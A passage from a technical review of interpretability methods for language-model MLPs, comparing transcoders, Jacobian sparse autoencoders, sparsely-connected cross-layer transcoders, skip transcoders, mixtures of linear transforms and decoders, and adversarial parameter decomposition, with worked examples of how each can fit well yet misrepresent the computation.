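It isn't clear that the MLP processes these bigrams as units. The transcoder's training rewards features for common patterns whether or not the MLP has a separate mechanism for them, and the result depends on the training method. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had a matching feature for 2.6% of bigrams, while one trained to work at several dictionary sizes had one for 21.7%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the original model represents the bigram and colour features. They didn't run the bigram test on their neuron-tied transcoders, so their results don't show whether tying features to neurons reduces the share of bigrams with a matching feature.

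Groups of neurons may be a better unit than either single neurons or unrestricted directions. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded neuron activations on many tokens as a matrix $A$ and approximated it as

$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature made of a small group of neurons, because the method keeps only the column's largest entries. $Y$ gives how strongly each feature contributes on each token. Since a feature consists of neuron activations, the MLP's own output weights determine the feature's output. These features steered the model's text towards a chosen concept more effectively than SAE features did, and detected concepts about as well.

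Shafran and colleagues' method describes activations that the original neurons have already produced, so unlike a transcoder, it doesn't replace the step from the MLP's input to those activations. But it does suggest what a better connection between features and neurons might look like, because the features for the days of the week shared a core group of neurons and differed in a few others that promoted or suppressed particular days. An NFT would have to assign each of these features to a single parent, and SNRL would have to fit both the shared and the distinguishing neurons into a group of four.

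## Does making feature interactions sparse also make them faithful?

Sparse features don't guarantee a readable graph, because each feature may depend slightly on thousands of earlier ones. The short note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, from circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most others. Methods that train for circuit sparsity simplify the connections between features, but a penalty on connections can favour a wrong description over a right one.

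### Sparse but wrong, dense but right

Unlike Jacobian matching, a sparsity penalty on the Jacobian does not compare it with the original layer. It only pushes the entries toward zero, usually by penalizing the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a layer turns the activations of two features into two outputs by multiplying them by $A$, while its replacement uses $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

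In the original layer, each feature promotes its own output and suppresses the other one. If the two features are always equally active in the training data, $A$ and $B$ give the same outputs, since both turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The absolute values of the entries add up to 6 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, so the sparsity penalty favours $B$. But with the second feature switched off, the original layer gives (2, −1), while $B$ gives (1, 0). The Jacobian-matching loss is 0 for $A$ and 4 for $B$, so it favours $A$, the dense map.

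A map can also become sparse and stay correct. If the features are the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the matrix $A$ becomes diagonal, with entries 1 and 3, but the layer still computes the same function. A sparse Jacobian is therefore more trustworthy if training can change the features but not the computation between them. It still doesn't prove that the features are right, because any linear map is diagonal for some choice of input and output directions.

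### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues leave the computation alone. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and keep the MLP itself in between. Let $d_x$ be the decoder of the input SAE, $f$ the MLP, $e_y$ the encoder of the output SAE, and $\tau_k$ a TopK function with $k$ active features. The map from input features to output features is

$$f_s=e_y\circ f\circ d_x\circ\tau_k$$

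The loss adds a penalty on this map's Jacobian to the two reconstruction errors:

$$L=\text{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\text{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the feature activations on the two sides. With 32,000 features in each SAE, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but at most $k^2$ of them can differ from zero. The function $\tau_k$ blocks any small change to an inactive input feature, and an output feature outside the top $k$ stays at zero. For $k=32$, that leaves 1,024 entries. In the older kind of MLP without gating, they have a simple formula:

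$$J_{\text{active}}=W_{y,\text{active}}^{\text{enc}}\,W_2\;\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\;W_1\,W_{x,\text{active}}^{\text{dec}}$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices, $z$ is the input to its neurons, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function.

Farnik and colleagues trained a pair of these SAEs on the smallest of EleutherAI's open Pythia models in 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9% to training time. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which uses a similar penalty, cites the result as a doubling of training time, but that figure compares two SAEs with one.

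Farnik and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder vector at 1 so that training couldn't shrink the derivatives just by rescaling features. They also checked that the Jacobian had become sparser and not just smaller. Measures that depend on all the entries fell, while those that depend mostly on the few largest stayed about the same.

On Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian much sparser and raised the prediction loss only slightly. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties worsened reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not determine the cause. The output SAE may lower the penalty by encoding less of the MLP's output.

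### What the derivatives leave out

To test whether a near-zero derivative can hide a large effect, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation, which has a median of 2.5, and ran the real MLP again. The derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Most of the exceptions had a derivative near zero but a large change, typically because the output feature was close to switching off. In a sample from the smallest model, these made up 2.1% of pairs, or about 21 of the 1,024 on each token. The penalty can't remove these connections because their derivatives are already near zero.

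The Jacobians of trained transformers were always much sparser than those of transformers with random weights, and the penalty increased sparsity by much more in the trained models. This suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model learned. But a trained model's activations also have more structure than a random model's, so the difference may not come only from the MLP's computation.

The control also doesn't show that the features are the ones the MLP uses. In the Boolean network, suppose the first-layer results e and g are both 1. If each has its own feature, the answer i has a derivative of 1 with respect to each, for a total of 2. With a single feature in the direction $(e+g)/\sqrt2$, the only derivative is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The merged feature therefore has a lower Jacobian penalty, and it uses one active feature instead of two. A dictionary with room for eight features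 could hold the four possible pairs as well as e, f, g and h. Its graph would then show one feature causing the answer and omit the AND, which the SAE's encoder would compute.

The strongest connections Farnik and colleagues found include one between two features in Pythia-410m that are both active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". The MLP apparently receives this information and writes it again, so the connection is easy to read but reveals little about how the MLP transforms its input. They describe interpreting such pairs as subtle and leave it to future work. Their method also covers only one MLP at a time.

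### Cutting connections throughout a model

jacobcd52, in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, applied the idea to a whole network. Each layer of Pythia-70m got a CLT and an SAE for the output of attention. The strength of a connection is the dot product of an earlier feature's decoder with a later feature's encoder, and a learned mask $M$ of zeros and ones decides which connections exist:

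$$\tilde F_d=\sigma\Big(\sum_u\big(M^{ud}\odot W_{\text{enc}}^{d}W_{\text{dec}}^{u}\big)\tilde F_u\Big)$$

$\tilde F_u$ and $\tilde F_d$ are the activations in an earlier and a later dictionary, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The forward pass rounds each entry of $M$ to 0 or 1, but the gradient is computed as if the entry varied continuously between them. The full version also includes frozen attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model.

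This kind of sparsity is stricter than Farnik and colleagues' version because two features are connected either on every input or on none, whereas a sparse Jacobian can have different large entries on each token.

Every training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the ordinary pass, they take the original model's activations as input. In the sparse pass, each feature receives input only from the earlier features connected to it. The loss contains the reconstruction error of both passes, a penalty on the number of connections, and a "faithfulness" term meant to keep the sparse pass close to the original model's circuits. jacobcd52 added the ordinary pass partly because the sparse pass alone might reproduce the activations by a different mechanism.

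Reconstruction improved when features had more connections, but it stayed worse than in ordinary dictionaries even when no connections were cut, because errors built up from layer to layer. Many features were permanently inactive. This problem was about as bad in ordinary dictionaries trained with the same code, so the mask can't be the main cause, but even more features were inactive in the sparse pass.

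When features had a median of about 100 connections, many of the strongest connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies drew on features for words like "university" and "faculty". Other connections did not, such as the one from a feature for "multi-", "double-" and "twin-" to a feature for counted objects, as in "three apples". jacobcd52 expects clear gains in interpretability only below about 20 connections, and doubts that these graphs are more useful than the strongest connections between ordinary SAEs, but nobody has compared the two.

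Memory is another obstacle, because each pair of dictionaries needs a mask entry for every pair of features. That is about 17 million entries with 4,096 features per dictionary and 4.3 billion with 65,536. jacobcd52 suggests keeping only about 1,000 candidate connections per feature.

### When one direction becomes 169 features

One feature in this model is active on capitalised words that follow "of". It had 169 connections to earlier features, most of them for "of" in different contexts. The computation seems to need only one general "of" direction, which the dictionaries had split into many specific features.

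A sparsity penalty can remove connections that the correct map needs. Suppose a later feature responds to animals in general, but the dictionary has 100 separate animal features, each connected to it with strength 0.5. The correct map has 100 entries, even though only one or two matter on any token. Cutting the connections from the 80 rarest animals would make the map much sparser and hardly raise the average error, but the later feature would no longer respond to those animals. A penalty on the Jacobian wouldn't push the dictionary towards a single general animal feature either, because it applies only to the few animal features active on each token.

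Adding a general "animal" feature doesn't fully solve the problem. jacobcd52 cites Lucius Bushnaq's argument that the general and specific directions can both matter, to different parts of the model. A dictionary whose features must add up to the activation can't represent both at full strength, because it would count the shared part twice. Researchers can group the specific features by hand, as Anthropic's team does in its graphs, but then the sparse connections come from the grouping rather than the training.

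The penalty on connections can even encourage shortcuts. In jacobcd52's design, every feature reads the network's initial residual stream directly, and the penalty ignores those connections. A faithful CLT for the Boolean network would need four penalized connections, from the features for e, f, g and h to a second-layer feature for the answer. The shortcut CLT needs none, and neither does a PLT that computes the answer directly from a, b, c and d. The ordinary pass doesn't prevent either solution, because both reconstruct every layer perfectly.

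### How many connections does a circuit need?

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing such designs. It measures how quickly a model's predictions worsen as connections between two dictionaries are removed. For every pair of features, the researchers estimate how strongly the earlier one affects the later one, using derivatives averaged along a path from zero to the actual activations. They keep the strongest $n$ connections. To compute each later feature, they zero out every earlier feature that has no remaining connection to it, decode the rest, and run the result through the real model. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against $n$, so lower is better.

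The experiment compared three designs on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The baseline was ordinary TopK SAEs. The second design was Jacobian SAEs, with the penalty tuned separately for each layer. These can't cover a whole transformer block because attention makes the Jacobian far too large. The third design, the staircase SAE, gives each layer all the features of earlier layers plus a new group, with shared weights, so a concept that persists through the network can keep the same feature. The table gives the change in score relative to TopK.

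| Design | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, MLP only | +602% | −25% | −10% | +14% | −1% |
| Staircase, MLP and skip connection | −55% | +2% | +7% | +10% | −3% |
| Staircase, whole transformer block | −7% | +65% | +107% | +126% | +64% |

The last column differs from the published totals because those were calculated by adding layer scores without converting them to the same power of ten. The published totals are an 8.5% improvement for Jacobian SAEs, a 19.2% improvement for staircase SAEs around the MLP, and a 29.5% deterioration across whole blocks. After conversion, the two improvements almost vanish and the deterioration more than doubles.

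Fillingham and colleagues prefer a relative score, which divides the area by the number of possible connections. Staircase SAEs score better on this measure in every layer. But around the MLP, a staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair. This alone halves the score and explains the whole advantage in layers 1 to 3. Across the last transformer block, a staircase pair has 20 times as many possible connections, or 5.2 million, but the measured curve stops at 262,144. The researchers warn that inactive features can inflate the relative score. On GPT-2 small, staircase SAEs were 39% better on the relative score and 23% worse on the absolute one. Human judges had no clear preference between the two kinds of features.

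Both scores also depend heavily on reconstruction. Half of the curve's width lies between 131,072 and 262,144 connections, far more than anyone would read. Fillingham and colleagues therefore also compared the pruned circuit with the unpruned dictionaries instead of the original model, which largely removes the effect of reconstruction. In layer 2, the strongest Jacobian penalty lowered this score by 91%, so it does concentrate the computation in fewer connections. But it also raised the main score to 2.6 times the TopK score, and the simplest circuit gave much worse predictions. The published comparison uses a weaker penalty, which changes the connections less.

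### Small circuits that predict well for the wrong reason

A small circuit can be unfaithful even if its predictions are accurate. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a later post by jacobcd52, found this in Gao and colleagues' transformers, whose weights are mostly zero. jacobcd52 trained masks to find the smallest set of components that could do a task. One task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender.

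On prompts where both people had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of those found only the circuit that uses the second name, and that circuit fails on almost all of the same-gender prompts. Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing the sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

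SCALAR is less exposed to this problem because it ranks connections by their estimated effect rather than searching for a set that gives the right answer. jacobcd52's CLT masks are learned, but they have to reproduce activations at every layer, which is harder than predicting one word. Either method could still remove connections that cancel each other out. If three connections contribute 2, 1 and −1 to a feature, keeping only the first gives the right total of 2, even though the model uses all three.

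Restoring some of the removed connections would expose the error, because adding back one changes the total to 3 or 1. A reply to the post recommends a test of this kind, in which an adversary chooses which discarded components to remove to do the most damage. None of the three studies of sparse interactions ran it. Farnik and colleagues came closest to testing the original mechanism when they changed input features and ran the real MLP, but they did not test the features themselves or measure effects beyond that layer's output.

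## Can a different kind of component be faithful by construction?

The remedies so far all keep the transcoder's basic unit, a feature that reads from one direction and writes along fixed ones. Other designs change the unit. Skip transcoders add a linear path beside the features, mixtures of linear transforms and mixtures of decoders replace features with whole matrices, and parameter decomposition splits up the network's own weights. These designs can fit an MLP more closely than a transcoder with the same number of active units, but their units differ greatly in size. Even components that sum exactly to the original weights can misrepresent how the network uses them.

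### Why a few features fit an MLP badly

Near any given input, an MLP is approximately a linear map. The MLPs in GPT-2 small have 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so this map can have a rank of up to 768. A transcoder with 32 active features has a local map of rank 32 at most, which also limits Jacobian matching. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) makes a similar point about the transcoder's output, which must lie in a 32-dimensional subspace.

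Suppose part of an MLP's computation adds half of its input back to the residual stream. The Jacobian of that part is half the identity matrix, which scales all 768 directions equally. Thirty-two features can reproduce only 32 of those directions, so their Jacobian alignment is at most $\sqrt{32/768}\approx0.20$. One extra matrix would reproduce this part exactly, with no active features.

### Skip transcoders

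A skip transcoder adds such a matrix:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

A skip transcoder's Jacobian is $W_{\text{skip}}$ plus the rank-one contributions of the active features, so it can have full rank no matter how few features are active. Google DeepMind trained skip transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, and the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* cites the theory that MLPs behave partly linearly as one reason.

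The extra path in a skip transcoder lowers reconstruction error, but on GPT-2 small it did not significantly improve the replacement score. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar with a replacement built from the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B, where adding a skip connection lowered FVU but not KL divergence. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Jacobian alignment between skip and ordinary transcoders.

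The gain in alignment could be small, because the linear path applies the same matrix to every input. In Olah's absolute-value model, the slope is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. If both are equally common, the best linear path is zero, and the features have to produce the entire output.

The path can also make the features misleading. Take a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, where $x$ is positive on 90% of tokens. A feature that copies the neuron is active on 90% of tokens. But it is also true that

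$$\text{ReLU}(x) = x + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

so a skip transcoder can send $x$ through the linear path and use a feature that is active on only the other 10%. The outputs and derivatives are the same as the neuron's, while the sparsity penalty is lower. A researcher looking at the features would see nothing on most of the tokens where the neuron is active, and a correction on the tokens where it is off.

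Attribution graphs become harder to read for the same reason. Any earlier feature can affect any later one through $W_{\text{skip}}$ with no feature in between, so the graph shows a direct connection even where the MLP computed part of the effect.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues replaced features with matrices that switch on and off. Their mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) computes

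$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

The gate $\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. $V_t$ compresses the input to a few numbers, and $U_t$ expands them into an output. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate's value by $\lVert U_tV_t\rVert_F$, much as a transcoder's penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the norm of its decoder.

The best version they found for Claude 3.5 Haiku mixed transforms of several sizes. For every transform of rank 512, it had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32, so each size used the same total number of parameters. Together, these 31 transforms had about as many parameters as 2,560 transcoder features.

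On the middle layer of Haiku, MOLTs had a much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same L0 and the same total number of parameters. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, the largest of which had about 10 million features. The transcoders had stopped improving at that scale, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning might explain this.

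They measured Jacobian alignment on a different model, the 18-layer one from *Circuit Tracing*. MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders at the same L0, and their scores held up better as they grew. The derivative shows why:

$$J(x)=\sum_t\Big[\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t+\phi'(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,(U_tV_tx)\,e_t^{\top}\Big]$$

A transform of rank 64 can contribute up to 64 directions to the Jacobian. The second term, from the gate, adds no more because its output is also in the range of $U_t$. Ten such transforms can give a Jacobian of rank 640, whereas ten transcoder features can give only rank 10.

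This also means that comparing at equal L0 favors the transforms. An active transform of rank 64 uses about 64 times as many parameters as an active feature, and a reader has to examine all of them to understand what it does. Lindsey and colleagues matched the total number of parameters but not the number active on each token, so we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain if both were matched.

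A better Jacobian also doesn't mean that the transforms follow the network's own divisions. In Olah's model, where every number lies between −1 and 1, three of them can add up to more than 2 only if all three are positive. A transform could copy all three numbers, with a gate that equals 1 when their sum exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. Whenever the gate is 1, the outputs and derivatives would be exactly right. The original model uses three separate neurons, but the penalty is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ for the single transform and 3 for three transforms that each copy one number. If such inputs were common enough, training might favour the single transform, provided the others could stay off. Checking derivatives would not expose this transform, although it does expose a transcoder's datapoint feature.

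The form suits gated MLPs well because each of their neurons is a gate times a rank-one matrix. A mixture with the right gating function could copy such an MLP exactly, using one transform per neuron, but the sparsity penalty and the larger ranks push training away from that solution.

Lindsey and colleagues judged the transforms' gates about as interpretable as transcoder features. They found one gate that is active on full stops and another that is active on Spanish text. A transform's matrix is harder to understand because the direction of its output depends on its input. The researchers trained SAEs before and after the MOLT and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly, but found the results difficult to interpret.

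Attribution graphs worked better. Each connection between two SAE features in these graphs is labeled with the transforms that produced it. Some connections made sense, but many ran through transforms for common words such as "is" or "Assistant". Other transforms added no information, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as somewhat more unwieldy than those built on transcoders.

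### Mixtures of decoders

Full-rank matrices would take far too many parameters if each were learned separately. For the 86,015 matrices that Oldfield and colleagues wanted in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the total would be 2.16 trillion. Their mixture of decoders (MxD) needs only 604 million because all the matrices share one base decoder $D$:

$$\text{MxD}(x)=\sum_n a_n W_n^{\top}z,\qquad W_n=D\,\text{diag}(c_n)$$

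Here $z$ contains the activations of an ordinary dense hidden layer, as wide as the original MLP's. The gates $a_n$ are sparse, with only the top $K$ active on each token. Each matrix $W_n$, called an expert, rescales the output coordinates of the base decoder by the numbers in $c_n$. If none of those numbers is zero, the expert has the same rank as $D$. The whole layer then simplifies to

$$\text{MxD}(x)=(C^{\top}a)\odot(D^{\top}z)$$

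where the rows of $C$ are the vectors $c_n$.

Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders to replace one MLP at a time in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every sparsity level they tested, MxDs preserved the models' predictions better than the other two, although skip transcoders had slightly more parameters. With the fewest active units, MxDs had a normalised reconstruction error up to ten times smaller than transcoders did. When continuing a prompt, models with an MxD also matched the original model's output for longer.

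High rank seems to be part of the reason. The trained experts averaged 99% of the maximum possible rank. When Oldfield and colleagues used a different mixture with low-rank experts, predictions worsened as the rank fell, but they were still much better than with transcoders.

The dense hidden layer is probably another reason, and it weakens the case for faithfulness. Suppose $z$ and $D$ copy the original MLP, and one expert is always active with every number in $c_n$ equal to 1. The MxD then reproduces the MLP exactly, including its Jacobian. Here $K=1$, because $K$ counts only the active gates and not the dense hidden units. But all 3,072 hidden units are as entangled as before, so the replacement does nothing to explain the MLP.

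Trained MxDs move partway towards this. Oldfield and colleagues found that one expert tended to become active on every input and perform a common base transformation, which the other experts adjusted for particular tokens. They could also train MxDs without a shared expert, with slightly worse performance. Their faithfulness tests compare outputs. They don't report Jacobian alignment, which the dense layer could raise without any contribution from the experts.

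The gates seem as meaningful as transcoder features. They did about as well at detecting 24 known properties of text, such as the topic of a news article. In a steering test, Oldfield and colleagues amplified 100 experts one at a time. Two language models rated the resulting text about as coherent and as focused on a shared concept as text steered with transcoder features. These tests show when an expert is active and what amplifying it does, but a researcher would still have to interpret the dense layer to learn how the expert turns its input into an output.

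### Splitting the original weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weight matrices into parts and tries to identify which parts each token needs, rather than training a new layer to imitate the old one. Bushnaq and colleagues call their version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and it was the baseline that stayed stable in their experiment with clean and error-propagating inputs.

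The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one components and a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

A component reads the direction $v_c$ and writes $u_c$. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent computations in superposition. A penalty keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

A separate neural network then gives every component a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token. A score of 1 means that the model needs the component there, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. The scoring network is a transformer whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, compared with 768 in the original model. Its input is the whole text, including words after the token that the language model can't use at that point, so the scores describe the model's computation but aren't part of it.

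Training tests the scores by weakening components. Each one is multiplied by a number

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1$$

so a fully needed component stays at 1, while an unneeded one can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always counts as unneeded. The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the model with the weakened components. Half of the weight goes to random values of $r_c$, and half to values that an optimiser chooses to make the predictions as bad as possible.

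Two more penalties keep the description short. One lowers the scores, so that few components count as needed on any token. The other discourages components that are needed often, because one rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated computations. If each computation is needed on two different tokens out of eight, the first penalty is the same whether they share a component or have one each. The second is proportional to $4\log_2 5\approx9.3$ for a shared component and $2\times2\log_2 3\approx6.3$ for two separate ones, so it favours splitting them.

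### Why the worst combination matters

Suppose two components change an output by +1 and −1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that always removes every unneeded component at once could count both as unneeded, although the model uses them. The optimiser would remove only one and shift the output by 1, so training has to count both as needed. The studies of sparse interactions lacked this kind of test.

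It also rules out memorisation. Suppose the model uses a weight equal to 1 on every token. A bad decomposition could split this weight into ten components equal to 1, each needed on a different tenth of the tokens, and an eleventh equal to −9, which together add up to 1. On any token, keeping only the needed component gives the right result, and so does keeping all 11. But keeping the needed component and three of the other copies gives 4. The faithful decomposition avoids this error because it has a single component that is needed on every token.

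The example also shows that it means little for the components to add up to the weights. Anyone can choose ten arbitrary matrices and define an eleventh as the difference between the weights and their sum, which is how VPD defines $\Delta$. The total is therefore correct by construction, but whether the components correspond to anything the network does depends on the losses and how well training minimises them.

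The original architecture itself gives some protection. Every weakened version of the network keeps the same layers and neurons, and no component can write directly to a later MLP's output. In the Boolean network of Lange and colleagues, a second-layer neuron produces the answer. Removing that neuron's weights changes the answer on the four true inputs, so a decomposition that preserves the answer has to count some second-layer component as needed on those inputs. Nobody seems to have run VPD on this network, but VPD could not use the CLT's shortcut there.

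### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers, which transcoders do not replace. They started with 38,912 components in 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were still in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token, or about 8.5 per matrix.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of components. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

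| Components kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The remainder therefore holds very little of what the model learned. The components marked as unneeded contribute something, since removing them all raises the loss more than randomly weakening them does.

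To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs. VPD raised the prediction loss less than PLTs and CLTs did at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output or active parameters. The last measure matters because a component of an MLP's weights has 3,840 parameters, compared with 1,536 for a PLT feature.

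This comparison favoured VPD because it is trained on the final prediction, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output. When the transcoders were also trained on the final prediction, VPD lost its overall lead, and its only remaining advantage was its stability across regimes.

VPD's components were about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary PLTs and CLTs, and easier than features from transcoders trained on the final prediction. In the intruder-detection test, this held only when scores below 0.1 were excluded, and including them made the results drastically worse. The attention components included some for the word "it" and for forms of "to be", and most were spread over several heads.

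Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model using one component, which is needed when the model predicts the rest of an emoticon. They changed the component's output direction so that the model would predict "o" there. The edit worked, but a small update to the same weight matrix, trained on 947 examples, made the same change with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, the update had fewer side effects than the component edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. They say they picked this case because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons.

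### Are they the right components?

A larger transcoder tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the standard size, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 components each time, and neither sparsity nor reconstruction changed much. By contrast, the number of features that PLTs and CLTs used grew almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries.

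The second test of splitting is less convincing. It measures the share of units in a small decomposition that have more than one close match in a large one. The share was 57% for PLTs and 2.7% for VPD. But a unit with no match at all also counts as unsplit, and VPD's components resemble one another only weakly across runs.

Runs with different random seeds show the same weakness. The average similarity of the best matches was about 0.5 for the input and output directions taken separately, and 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. Random starting weights gave 0.01, so the runs do partly agree. But even if the number of components is stable, a researcher who repeated the decomposition would get noticeably different components to interpret. If a network has many equally faithful decompositions, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect, a component belongs to just one of many valid ways of dividing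 the computation, and claiming that the network contains it as a separate part would require further evidence.

It is uncertain whether these decompositions are equally faithful, because VPD doesn't fully pass its own test. Removing the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded components found in 20 steps of optimisation changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160. A model that gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some of these combinations makes the model far worse than uniform guessing.

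Perfect resistance would be the wrong goal, though. If 100 circuits are idle on a token, with half adding 0.01 to an output and half subtracting 0.01, they have no effect together, but removing the 50 negative ones shifts the output by 0.5. An optimiser that can search for such combinations will make the model seem to need circuits it is hardly using. To prevent this when they evaluate the decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that recur. The large failures above occurred even with this restriction. The researchers expect that better training could make VPD considerably more robust, but they don't know how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

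Weight components also leave part of the calculation unexplained. A component of an MLP's first weight matrix writes to as many as 3,072 neurons, where its effect combines with those of other components before the activation function is applied. VPD's graphs show how strongly one component influences another but not what function connects them, and the graphs alone are not enough to compute the model's output. A transcoder feature is simpler in this respect because it has its own activation function and a fixed output direction.

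Scale is the most immediate obstacle. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder and about 52 billion for the language model. Each training step includes several updates to the damaging combination, and the scoring network has to grow with the model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger and especially deeper models may need more of these updates. To reduce the compute needed, they suggest decomposing a model for only one kind of text, which would find only the components the model uses on that text.
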